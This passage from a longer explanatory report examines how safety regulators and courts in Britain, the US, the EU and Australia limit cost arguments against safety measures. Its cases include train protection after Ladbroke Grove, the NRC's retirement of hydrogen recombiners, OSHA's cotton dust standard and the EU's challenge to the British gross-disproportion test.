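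HSE would reply that a new device does not become good practice until the regulator has considered its cost. A decision about asbestos shows that cost can stop a standard from rising. In May 2026 HSE kept the British limit at 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air, although the European Union had lowered its own. HSE's *Asbestos control limit review published* gives as one reason that a lower limit would impose significant costs on businesses without a corresponding reduction in exposure. It also mentions the difficulty of measuring such low levels. The asbestos limit is a legal limit rather than good practice, but HSE could reason the same way about a code or a guide.

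It is less clear how a standard can be lowered once it has become too expensive. HSE is reviewing the lifting and pressure rules for burdens it can remove without compromising safety. This would help with requirements that achieve nothing, but not with those that achieve a little at enormous cost.

### Who writes the standard, and when does it apply?

Much good practice comes from the industries that have to pay for it, through guides published by their trade associations. An industry could therefore agree on a low standard and then defend its conduct by pointing out that it met that standard. Such standards can require very little; at the time of the Texas City explosion, the guidance on siting trailers set no minimum distance from hazards.

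The main safeguard is that regulators don't have to recognise an industry's guidance. ONR asks its staff to record where industry guidance differs from its own view and to try to resolve the differences. The safeguard works only if the regulator knows enough to spot a low standard, which it may not where the companies employ most of the experts. The fourth step of the procedure also offers some protection, since even a company that meets the standard has to ask what more it could do.

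Not all industry guidance is lenient, though. OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), the later edition of the offshore industry's guidance, still has a section on avoiding reverse ALARP.

A company can also argue that a standard is not relevant to its plant. Sometimes this is true, and the company needs more protection than the standard provides. NOPSEMA gives the example of lifeboats, whose capacity is rated under the international code assuming each person weighs 75 or 82.5 kilograms, depending on when the boat was built. If the people on a platform weigh 90 kilograms on average, a boat rated for 60 people at 75 kilograms can safely carry only 50, so an operator that relied on the rating could leave ten people without a place.

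The same kind of argument can also reduce protection. Operators mark out zones where flammable gas may be present and must take special precautions inside them. NOPSEMA expects an operator to enlarge a zone if measurements show that gas spreads further than the standard assumes, but it allows a smaller zone if the operator can demonstrate that this is reasonable.

If a company persuades the regulator that no standard is relevant, it must still reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and ONR expects it to compare its options more rigorously than if there were a relevant standard. But the company can now use cost-benefit analysis for the whole decision, which may be why it argued that no standard was relevant.

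The best approach is probably to start from the closest available standard and make the company explain exactly why its plant is different. ONR inspectors similarly treat any available good practice as a starting point for unusual plants. ONR also discourages companies from mixing standards when one covers the whole subject, which makes it harder to pick the cheapest part of each.

### Old plants

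HSE expects a new plant to meet current good practice from the start. The owner of an existing plant must also compare it with current good practice, but needs to adopt newer measures only so far as is reasonably practicable. Fitting a measure to a finished plant may cost far more than including it in the design. The work can also be dangerous, and the measure will provide fewer years of benefit in an old plant.

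In an invented example, a new standard calls for fire-resistant walls that would prevent £30,000 of harm. The walls would cost £50,000 in a new plant and £400,000 in an old one, and the disproportion factor is 10. The new plant must have the walls because they are good practice. At the old plant, the ratio of cost to benefit is about 13, which exceeds the factor, so the owner may leave them out. HSE would then expect the owner to look for a partial solution. If protecting only the control room would cost £60,000 and prevent £20,000 of harm, the ratio is 3 and the owner must protect it.

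This exception brings the cost test back for much of industry, because most plants at any time are existing rather than new. It also gives owners a reason to keep repairing an old plant, since a replacement would have to meet every current standard.

The exception covers only improvements that the plant has never had, not the removal of a protection, and the owner must still prove gross disproportion. Like Australia's rail regulator, ONR accepts a short remaining life as a reason only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, and ONR adds that this date should typically be no more than ten years away.

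NOPSEMA applies similar reasoning to mobile drilling rigs. Some rigs in Australian waters meet only the 1979 version of the international code for their design. Later versions treat ballast control, which keeps a floating rig stable, very differently because of the loss of the Ocean Ranger, a rig that sank with everyone on board. NOPSEMA expects the owner of an older rig to address this weakness. The owner must adopt the current code or equivalent measures unless it can show that this is not reasonably practicable, and the rig's age alone is not enough to show that.

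### Where there is no practice to follow

With a new kind of system, the company may find no established good practice at the second step. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* explains that HSE wrote its ALARP guidance for these situations and for industries that risk a disaster. The company may then use cost-benefit analysis to help justify its choice of design, but it is likely to have very little data for the calculation.

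Taking good practice as given can still help with parts of a new system. A plant with a novel process may have ordinary cranes and pressure vessels that detailed standards already cover. But NOPSEMA warns that such standards work better for individual pieces of equipment than for a whole facility with an unusual combination of hazards. When uncertainty is great, it expects operators to use worst-case assumptions and to put safety controls ahead of economic considerations.

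Some engineers would go further and drop the numbers altogether. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that predicting the probability of a rare accident is guesswork, citing the ASSURANCE exercise among other evidence. He would replace prediction with a "well-reasoned argument" in which the company shows that it has identified the foreseeable hazards, that each barrier works against the accidents it is meant to stop, and that no single fault can disable several barriers at once. The company would follow good practice, and could reject a further measure only if it showed, by reasoning or by appeal to society's expectations, that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

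Miller illustrates this with the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two people. Operating errors let a metal vessel get too cold, and it fractured. A more expensive material could have made this kind of fracture practically impossible. An analyst might have used average rates of human error to justify relying on the operators instead. Miller objects that these averages would not have described the particular decisions and pressures at Longford. He thinks the company should have worked through the ways operators could cause a fracture, and added barriers until no foreseeable mistake could cause one.

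Miller also criticises the decision not to install automatic train protection, which could have prevented the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which 31 people died. A cost-benefit analysis had put the system's cost at 3.1 times its benefit, and the public inquiry still considered the analysis sound after the crash. Miller thinks the likely errors were far too large for a ratio of 3.1 to be conclusive. HSE's own rules support him, because inputs that may be wrong by a factor of three could easily reverse the result. The ratio was also well below 10, the factor HSE had suggested for high risks to the public.

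Miller's broader claims are less convincing. He argues mathematically that once the uncertainty exceeds a factor of ten, the expected benefit tends towards infinity and every proposed measure becomes mandatory. Greater uncertainty can raise the expected benefit a great deal, but not without limit, because experience rules out the highest frequencies. For example, if a plant has run for 25 years without an explosion, the frequency cannot plausibly be one a month. Miller also reviews 13 well-known accidents and concludes that prediction would have been useless or harmful in all of them. But a list of accidents leaves out any that prediction helped to prevent, and in some cases he assumes that a calculation influenced the decision without showing that it did.

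His method also doesn't fully avoid probability. He would let a company dismiss an explosion as unforeseeable if it required an unlikely pipe rupture, an unlikely wind and the failure of a shutdown system, all independent of one another. This is a judgement about how likely the explosion is. Without a number, an inspector may find it harder to see how much the company is relying on that judgement.

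Miller has himself used well-reasoned arguments to reject what others considered good practice. One such practice was shutting down an offshore gas platform if its fire-fighting system failed. He found that the system could not stop a fire from spreading and would produce large quantities of superheated steam. Maintaining it also exposed technicians to the risk of helicopter flights. He used the same approach to reject extra radar for detecting ships and a separate platform for living quarters. He reports that the work uncovered hazards nobody had noticed and that regulators became more involved as a result, but he gives only his own account.

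These decisions may have been right. But the bar in HSE's checklist applies only to cost-benefit analysis, so a company could get round it by making the same case in words. HSE closes this gap in its 2003 policy, where it expects any alternative to protect people as well as good practice would, whatever kind of argument the company uses.

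## When is it right to refuse or retire a costly safety measure?

Companies that must follow good practice whatever it costs will sometimes spend a great deal to prevent very little harm. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think this is worse than wasteful, because the money could have protected somebody else. Suppose one safety measure costs £10 million for each death it prevents and another costs £1 million. An organisation that spends £10 million on the first saves one person, when the same sum spent on the second could have saved ten. The other nine deaths are harder to notice than deaths in an accident, because nobody can say who would have been saved, but they matter just as much.

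In UKOPA's hypothetical pipeline example, protective slabs cost about £25 million for each casualty they prevent, and thicker pipe costs about £62 million. An operator with many similar pipelines and a fixed budget would therefore prevent about two and a half times as many casualties with slabs as with thicker pipe.

Such comparisons are less precise than they look. Each cost per life relies on an estimate of how often the accident happens, and another team's estimate could move a measure against a rare accident from the top of the list to the bottom. Costs can also rise as a measure is used up. Once every suitable pipeline has slabs, the operator can't prevent another casualty for £25 million, and preventing the next one may cost far more. The total number of lives saved also doesn't show whose lives they are, which matters to the people who live beside the pipeline.

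The argument also depends on somebody spending the saving on safety. A company that drops a £10 million measure may pay the money to its shareholders instead. Under ALARP, it shouldn't need that saving to fund the £1 million measure. Preventing a death for £1 million costs less than the £2.5 million at which UKOPA values preventing one, so the law already obliges the company to do it, and the company can't plead that it can't afford both. The argument is much stronger when a budget is fixed, or when a measure uses up something that money can't quickly buy, such as experienced engineers' time.

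### Hospitals with no shared test

The National Health Service (NHS) has a fixed budget and has to care for the whole population. If a hospital applied ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, it might have to spend its last £1 million preventing £100,000 of harm on one ward, when the same money could have prevented £1 million of harm on another.

In *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?* (2017), Sujan, Habli and colleagues interviewed 21 people from aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, and road and rail transport. They then asked 20 people with roles in health care, including managers, doctors and nurses, what hospitals could learn from those industries.

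In the five industries, companies justify their decisions under some form of ALARP and record their reasons, usually in a safety case that the regulator can challenge. The interviewees knew the weaknesses of cost-benefit analysis, including that people can adjust its assumptions until they get the answer they want. But one, from the petrochemical industry, described using it to persuade directors to spend money on safety.

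Health care had no equivalent framework. A team at one hospital studied the care of kidney patients having surgery and found 99 risks. It worked on only the six it ranked highest because it lacked the time, resources and authority to do more. The team had no guidance on what level of risk was acceptable or how much to spend.

In the final survey, everyone agreed that health care lacked understanding and openness about how people weigh cost against safety, and 92% agreed that changes go ahead when they feel right, have political support and seem to make financial sense. One situation they had discussed was a hospital that cuts staff to save money and may increase the risk to patients. Unless someone has to estimate the extra harm, nobody can check later whether the saving did more good elsewhere.

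This evidence is thin. The health care participants all had a strong interest in patient safety, and no patients took part. Every percentage in the survey matches a whole number of people out of 12, which suggests that only 12 filled it in. Sujan and colleagues collected opinions rather than injury figures, so they can't show that the lack of a framework makes hospitals more dangerous. The participants also didn't want to copy industry. Only half supported requiring ALARP in the NHS, while 83% wanted the NHS to have a structured process for these decisions and its own definition of acceptable risk.

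### Automatic Train Protection

British railways had a shared framework and used it to turn down an expensive measure. In the 1990s trains had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a warning as the train approaches a red signal and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond, but a driver can cancel the warning and carry on. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) uses a computer to take control and stop the train. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports that the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash recommended fitting ATP across the network after trials on two railways, but the national plan ended in 1995 because of its cost.

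*The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (1996) reviews the decision on automatic train protection (ATP) and describes the system as certain to save lives but costing far more than its benefits were worth. The accidents it could prevent were rare. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that they caused about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995).

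Miller cites a cost-to-benefit ratio of 3.1 for ATP. At that ratio, the railway could refuse ATP under HSE's old factor for low risks to the public, but not under its factor for high risks. Passengers face a low risk on average.

The railway developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) instead. Equipment on the track triggers the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Railtrack, which ran the tracks after privatisation, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of accidents caused by passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. The table combines these estimates with Miller's ratio, assuming that ATP would prevent all such accidents. Sums are per £100 of harm that ATP would prevent.

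| Choice | Cost | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP | £310 | £100 | 3.1 |
| TPWS | £62 | £65 | 0.95 |
| Extra for choosing ATP over TPWS | £248 | £35 | 7.1 |

On these figures TPWS roughly pays for itself, while choosing ATP instead would cost about £7 for each extra pound of harm prevented. This is a good case for refusing ATP, because the railway could prevent most of the harm with TPWS and have a large sum left for other uses.

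These figures are uncertain, though. Hansard (2002) contains a later industry estimate that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent. At 80%, the ratio in the last row rises to 12.4. With a factor of 10, the railway would have to choose ATP under the earlier estimate but could refuse it under the later one. TPWS also became much more complex and expensive than its designers had planned. Its estimated cost exceeded £450 million, so Railtrack's 20% may have been too low.

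Fitting ATP to part of the network might have been worth the cost. In July 1995 an MP claimed that the busiest 30% of the network carried 80% of passenger miles, though a minister disputed his figures (Hansard, 1995). If the MP was right, and if cost followed the length of the network and risk followed passenger miles, the ratio of cost to benefit for that part would be about 1.2. The real ratio would be higher because the trains also need equipment. Even so, before an organisation rejects a measure entirely, it should check whether the measure is worth adopting in part of its operations.

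### Did the crashes prove the decision wrong?

In 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall and crashed, killing seven people. A similar crash at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31. These crashes alone do not show that the railway should have bought Automatic Train Protection (ATP) for the whole network.

The Southall crash doesn't support that conclusion. The train belonged to one of the railways running the trials and already had ATP, but the system was not in use. Its AWS was also off, because of a fault that had been reported but not corrected. Dyer says that running trains without AWS was not uncommon, and that before the crash Great Western was recording almost ten AWS faults a week. The railway had let an established protection lapse, and buying more ATP would not have switched on either system.

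At Ladbroke Grove, ATP should have stopped the train, and TPWS would have too. The railway had turned down ATP, the expensive system, and had not yet installed TPWS, the cheaper one. TPWS was meant to be simple and quick to install, but work on it slowed during privatisation, and in 1999 the government set a deadline several years away for fitting it. Nobody knows whether ATP would have been installed any sooner, given that British Rail took from the 1950s to the 1980s to fit AWS.

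Even without these complications, a crash can't show by itself that the 1995 decision was wrong. A sound analysis would have allowed for some chance of a disaster like Ladbroke Grove. The deaths count against the analysis only if they suggest that it underestimated the risk. The expected harm would have to be 3.1 times greater for the benefit of ATP to equal its cost. Two crashes in two years are a good reason to re-examine the risk estimate, but too few to settle whether it was too low. In 2000 a minister said that the railway's 1994 estimates would need recalculating for any specific proposal (Hansard, 2000).

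Riddington, Beck and Cowie argue in *Evaluating train protection systems* that analysts can do better than reduce a rare disaster to a single expected value. An average hides the difference between one death every year and 30 deaths at once every 30 years. Showing the full range of outcomes would help a government see what risk it is accepting, but it would still have to decide how much to spend.

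After the crashes, Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen led a joint inquiry into train protection. They recommended no significant extension of British Rail's ATP, which was old technology and still unreliable. They considered TPWS a sensible stopgap, despite serious doubts about its effectiveness. The basic version could stop a train travelling at 74 miles per hour within the standard distance beyond a signal, if the train had good enough brakes, but about a third of the network allowed speeds above 75. For the longer term, they wanted a European system that works similarly to ATP.

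Uff and Cullen accepted that any future system of this kind would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support, but they found general agreement that Britain should have one. They regarded cost-benefit analysis as only one factor in the decision. Miller reads the public inquiry as upholding the original analysis, but Dyer says nobody asked the joint inquiry whether the systems it considered passed a cost-benefit test, and that it made no judgement on this.

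A government may reasonably decide to spend more on preventing disasters because the public finds them especially horrifying. But rail was already by far the safest way to travel by land, so spending the money for train protection on road improvements might have saved more people. If the cost of train protection raised fares, some passengers might have driven instead, at greater risk. Uff and Cullen warned that a shortage of experienced signal designers and technicians might also determine how fast the work could be done. The Health and Safety Executive's *Train Protection*, a later economic review, advised against the joint inquiry's timetable for the European system, although it also found many weaknesses in the industry's economic analysis.

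ATP had never been standard across the network, so the railway was declining a new measure. The rule about taking good practice as given would not have prevented that decision. Retiring a protection that the regulator already requires is harder to justify.

### The hydrogen recombiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) retired a costly safety measure in 2003, when it stopped requiring hydrogen recombiners. A recombiner removes hydrogen by combining it with oxygen to form water. When nuclear fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen, which can burn or explode and break the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping.

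The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), which announced the change, gives the history. In 1978 the NRC told operators to plan for an accident in which up to 5% of the cladding reacted. At Three Mile Island the next year, about 45% did. The NRC then required stronger protection for the more vulnerable designs. Some operators had to keep oxygen out of the containment, which they do by filling it with nitrogen. Others had to install igniters to burn off hydrogen before too much builds up. But the NRC still required recombiners designed for the smaller accident.

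Research in the 1980s and 1990s showed that this was the wrong accident to design for. The smaller release of hydrogen would not break the containment early, even without a recombiner. A severe accident would produce far too much hydrogen for the recombiners to handle in the first 24 hours, except in containments full of nitrogen, where it couldn't burn anyway. The NRC therefore stopped requiring recombiners but still required nitrogen, igniters and hydrogen monitors. It allowed operators to use good commercial monitors instead of specially qualified ones.

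For 73 of the country's 103 reactors, the NRC found essentially no increase in risk. This finding is unusually reliable because it doesn't depend on how often severe accidents happen. A recombiner that can't handle the hydrogen from a severe accident is no more useful if such accidents are more likely.

The decision was less straightforward for the other 30 reactors, which rely on nitrogen. Several days after a severe accident, radiation could split enough water into hydrogen and oxygen to make the gas flammable, and a recombiner might then help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* contains a calculation for one such reactor over 35 more years of operation.

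| Effect of removing the recombiners | Value in 2002 dollars |
|---|---|
| More risk to public health | −$21,300 |
| More risk to property nearby | −$1,300 |
| Less radiation exposure for workers | +$23,000 |
| Saving on operation and maintenance | +$470,000 |
| One-off costs of the change | −$32,500 |
| Net benefit | about +$438,000 |

The NRC deliberately used a pessimistic estimate of the harm to the public without recombiners. It assumed that every accident of this kind would then burst the containment, and it used the radiation doses from a faster, more harmful failure. Even under these assumptions, keeping the recombiners would expose maintenance workers to about as much harm as it spared the public.

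The figure for workers is less certain, because the NRC guessed how much time they spent near the equipment and only some plants have recombiners inside the containment. At a plant where workers would gain nothing from removal, it would save $437,500 and add $22,600 of harm, a ratio of about 19. HSE's discount rates would reduce the ratio to about 15, still above a disproportion factor of 10. But these ratios depend on the NRC's estimate that the relevant accidents happen about once in 140,000 years. If they were ten times as frequent, the ratio would fall to about 2, and an operator applying ALARP with a factor of 10 would have to keep the recombiners.

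The NRC's staff had to show that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings were large enough to justify the change. The agency did not have to prove gross disproportion.

People outside the operating companies also examined the proposal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews safety questions for the NRC, supported the work in 2000 and 2001 and recommended final approval in its *Draft Final Risk-Informed Revision to 10 CFR 50.44* (2003). The NRC published a draft for comment and received 14 letters, seven from licensed operators. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a citizens' group, objected that the change served only the companies' financial interests.

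The group had some reason for suspicion, because a reactor owners' group had supplied the main cost figures and the NRC openly intended to reduce the burden on the industry. But the NRC did not grant every request. Bob Christie of Performance Technology, whose petition had called for many of the same changes, also wanted to end the requirement for hydrogen monitors. The NRC refused because operators need the monitors to judge how badly the reactor core is damaged.

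France made the opposite choice. In 2001 its regulator ordered the national power company to install another type of recombiner in all its pressurised water reactors, about 40 per plant, to cope with a severe accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributed the disagreement to different methods of analysis and standards for the containment. It had concluded that burning hydrogen was not a significant threat to the large containments at many American plants. The case for removal needed this finding, because evidence that a protection is too small to work could justify installing a bigger one as easily as removing it.

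After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked at hydrogen again and decided not to tighten its rule. In *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020), it rejected a petition for stricter requirements that the Natural Resources Defense Council had filed nine years earlier. This gives some support to the 2003 decision, but the NRC was reviewing its own work.

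### What makes retirement defensible?

The recombiner decision was defensible mainly because it relied on new evidence about the hazard. HSE similarly allows companies to relax controls when circumstances change. The best evidence shows why the measure doesn't work or is no longer needed, as the research on hydrogen did. Wanting to save money is not evidence about the hazard, and a long period without accidents is much weaker evidence, partly because the measure may have prevented them.

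Someone who doesn't benefit from the saving should then review the evidence and have the power to refuse. The NRC came close to this. It made one decision for the whole industry instead of letting each company argue from its own estimates, turned down part of what Christie wanted, and published its calculations so others could find the weak points.

The people at risk should also end up with equal or better protection overall. This is easy to show if the old measure did nothing. If it gave some protection, a company might claim to have made up for the loss elsewhere, and then it matters who gains. Offsetting the public's loss with the workers' benefit, as the NRC did, is tolerable when both are tiny. With larger risks, it would allow a company to make one group safer by putting another at greater risk. Any replacement should be working before the old measure is removed. The railway's experience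 with TPWS shows how long a "quick" substitute can take, and the delay would have been more dangerous if the railway had been removing a system that worked.

Whether the savings must go to safety depends on the company's argument for dropping the measure. If the measure is useless, nobody is worse off if the company drops it and keeps the savings. But a company that gives up some protection because the money could save more lives elsewhere should have to say where, and then spend it there. That spending must go beyond what the law already requires, since the company would have had to meet those requirements anyway.

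The NRC expected its change to free resources for more important risks, but it did not require operators to spend the savings that way. It already knew that the igniters at some plants relied on mains or generator power and would not work in a total power failure, a problem the savings could have helped fix. The citizens' group wanted the new rule to require igniters that would, but the NRC left the problem to a separate review. After Fukushima, the NRC called for backup power for the igniters in its guidance. In 2003 it could have let those plants retire their recombiners on condition that they fixed the igniters first.

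## Which other legal rules limit arguments from cost?

Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped requiring recombiners, it had to find that the public would still have "adequate protection". This phrase, from the main American law on nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Act, refers to a level of safety that companies must reach whatever the cost. Other legislators and courts have limited cost arguments by asking only whether an industry can achieve a measure, by considering cost late in the decision, or by treating it as one consideration among several. They also disagree about who must prove that a measure is worthwhile.

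### A floor that ignores cost

The NRC can order changes to a plant it has already licensed, which American regulators call "backfitting". Its first backfitting rule, from 1970, let it order any change that gave substantial additional protection. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the NRC was not systematically improving older plants under this rule, while a task force inside the NRC claimed that orders made under it had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have reduced safety. In 1985 the NRC added a condition that the benefits of a change must justify its cost.

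The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. The judges found two levels of safety in the Atomic Energy Act. Congress ordered the NRC to ensure adequate protection, without mentioning cost, and in a separate section allowed it to demand more. Because the NRC does not have to use this second power, it may consider cost when deciding whether to do so.

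The judges barred the NRC from considering cost both when it defines adequate protection and when it applies that standard to a particular plant. The 1985 rule violated the first prohibition, because the NRC had told the court that it would compare costs with benefits before tightening the standard. Companies still could not cite cost as a reason not to meet the standard once it was set.

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on the reasoning in a 1973 licensing decision that people's need for electricity does not make a nuclear plant safer. It also cited a 1961 Supreme Court case about a company that started building a reactor before getting approval to operate it. The money already spent could not count in the company's favour when it applied for an operating licence. This blocks a tactic described earlier, in which a company leaves a measure out of the design and then complains about the cost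 of adding it.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, the current text, lets the NRC order a change only if a documented analysis shows that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. This condition does not apply when the change is necessary for adequate protection, when the NRC is redefining what is adequate, or when a plant does not comply with its licence or an existing rule. In these cases, cost may still help decide between two ways of reaching the required level.

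The exception for existing rules works much like taking good practice as given, because a company cannot escape a requirement by showing that it is poor value. Beyond existing requirements, though, the American rule is much weaker than ALARP, and it puts the burden of proof on the regulator instead of the company. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $3 million and prevent $1 million of harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, a British operator would have to install it. An American operator could wait for an order, and the NRC could hardly justify the cost unless the plant's protection was inadequate without the safeguard.

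The strength of the floor also depends on what "adequate" means. The judges accepted that it does not mean zero risk and left the definition to the NRC. A commissioner who thinks a measure is too expensive can conclude that protection is adequate without it, and outsiders may be unable to tell that cost influenced the decision. The floor does not shield protections above it from arguments about cost, which is how the NRC could retire the recombiners.

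### What an industry can achieve

American law bases standards for toxic substances at work on what is feasible, rather than by comparing their costs and benefits. Congress told the Secretary of Labor to set standards that protect every worker from serious damage to health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets the standards on the Secretary's behalf, limited workers' exposure to cotton dust. The dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung". An estimated 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease.

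In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan* (1981), the cotton industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the benefits of its cotton dust standard and the cost of compliance, which OSHA put at $656.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

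The judges gave the example of a feasibility analysis that supports a limit of 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air and a cost-benefit analysis that supports 1,000. If OSHA had to apply both tests, it would have to choose 1,000, and the requirement to do what is feasible would have no effect.

For yarn making, OSHA had chosen a limit of 200 micrograms of cotton dust per cubic meter of air. The industry wanted 500, which OSHA expected to leave a quarter of the workers with at least some byssinosis. A union wanted 100, which OSHA rejected because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. OSHA could settle both disputes without assigning a monetary value to workers' health.

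In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA, read the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling as forbidding OSHA to weigh costs against benefits when it decides what is feasible. But the part of the Act at issue covers only toxic materials and harmful physical agents. The Court left open whether ordinary safety standards, such as those for machine guards, require some comparison of costs and benefits.

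Cost still matters under this test because an industry has to survive the standard. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, explains that OSHA presumes a standard is economically feasible if compliance costs an industry less than 1% of its revenue and less than 10% of its profits. Above those levels, OSHA looks more closely. The courts allow a standard that would ruin some marginal firms, but not one that threatens the existence or competitive structure of the industry. OSHA has to support its conclusion with substantial evidence.

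This can produce strange results, as two invented industries show.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Yearly profit | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $80 million | $10 million |
| Value of harm prevented each year | $5 million | $50 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.8% | 2% |
| Cost as a share of profit | 8% | 50% |
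| Cost ÷ benefit | 16 | 0.2 |

OSHA could presume that the measure is feasible for industry A, although even ALARP with a factor of 10 would not require it. Industry B's measure has benefits worth five times its cost, but it fails the initial screen and OSHA might have to abandon it. HSE avoids the second result by ignoring what a company can afford. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have similarly criticised feasibility standards, warning that they lack a moral basis and can lead to too little regulation.

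In the four standards that *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* examines, technology limited OSHA more than money did. OSHA treats a limit as technologically feasible if most operations can meet it most of the time, using ventilation, enclosures and safer working methods that some firms already use. For hexavalent chromium, a cancer-causing form of the metal, OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre but settled on 5, because many workplaces could not reach 1 with such controls. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at the weaker limit would cause 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. Averaged over those years, the risk is between 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the upper figure equals HSE's limit for workers.

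Keeping cost-benefit analysis out of a decision does not guarantee a strict standard. Masks could have lowered chromium exposure further, but OSHA leaves them out when deciding what is technologically feasible, even though it requires them for some jobs. It has reasons for this, since masks are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk, and the stricter limit would have raised the share of workers who needed them from 3.5% to 9.5%. But leaving masks out affected the limit as much as a disproportion factor could have. OSHA also depends on evidence of what firms already do, so it struggles to demand much more than common practice.

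### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

European Union law on medical devices has stricter wording. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and they have argued for years with regulators and certification bodies about whether this allows them to consider cost at all.

The dispute became most acute over ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its 2007 edition described ALARP as one way to decide when to stop reducing a risk. The 2012 European edition added a warning that ALARP includes economic considerations, which the EU's directives did not allow. Taken literally, this exclusion raises the problem Lord Justice Asquith saw in a duty to do everything physically possible, because a manufacturer can nearly always add another sensor or backup battery.

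The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. For example, the maker of an insulin pump may leave out a second battery if it would make the pump so heavy that some patients would stop wearing it. But the maker must fit a better alarm that has no medical drawback, even if the alarm adds €20 to the cost of each pump and prevents only €1 of harm per pump. Under ALARP, the maker could leave the alarm out at almost any disproportion factor in use.

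Cost could still matter indirectly. The Regulation requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which depends partly on what other firms could afford to sell. A manufacturer might also argue that a safeguard which priced the pump beyond most hospitals' budgets would reduce its benefit to patients. The Regulation's definition concerns the benefits and risks of using the device for its intended purpose, so this argument fits it poorly. But patients who never get the pump may come to harm, so the argument has some moral force even if it is weak in law.

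The manufacturer must show in its technical documentation that it has met the requirement. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent certification body checks this before the device goes on sale.

### Cost considered last

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted in some form, keeps the gross disproportion test but controls when a company may use it. Section 18 defines what is "reasonably practicable" by listing what the company must weigh:

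- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
- how much harm it might do;
- what the company knows, or ought to know, about the risk and ways of reducing it;
- whether suitable ways of reducing it are available;
- after assessing all this, the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

A company that starts with a budget and looks for the best protection it can buy is therefore working in the wrong order. It should know which measure would protect people best, and what it would give up by choosing another, before it considers cost. The reference to what the company *ought* to know also makes it harder to ignore precautions that are standard elsewhere.

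If a measure costs 20 times the harm it prevents, the ratio is 20 whether the company calculates it first or last, and nothing in section 18 specifically prevents the company from using that ratio against an established protection. The order of the questions is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can tell which one the company asked first only if the company kept honest records.

In Australia, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company failed to do something reasonably practicable. In Britain, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The two tests are otherwise similar, but because of this difference, doubt about whether a measure was worth its cost helps the company in Australia and hurts it in Britain.

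### Europe's challenge to the British test

The European Commission once tried to have the British test declared unlawful. The EU's 1989 Framework Directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble says that safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The Commission objected that British law let employers escape this duty by proving gross disproportion.

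It had some support from the history of the directive. Earlier EU directives had included the words "reasonably practicable", but later ones dropped them, and the working group that drafted the Framework Directive refused a request from Britain and Ireland to put them back. The trade union institute ETUI-REHS counts this among the setbacks Britain suffered because it refused to compromise in such negotiations.

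Britain replied that employers had to provide a safe workplace, not guarantee that nobody would be hurt. It pointed out that an employer was automatically guilty of a crime unless it could prove gross disproportion, that British courts ignored the employer's finances, and that Britain had among the fewest workplace accidents in the EU.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive does not require governments to make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault, and that the Commission had not proved its complaint about the British clause. The court did not endorse gross disproportion as the right balance between cost and safety. The Health and Safety Executive nevertheless announced in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the court had "upheld" a key element of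 British law. McDonald was more cautious in *Being reasonable*, noting that the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had supported dismissing the case but had written an opinion that might still cause trouble for such clauses.

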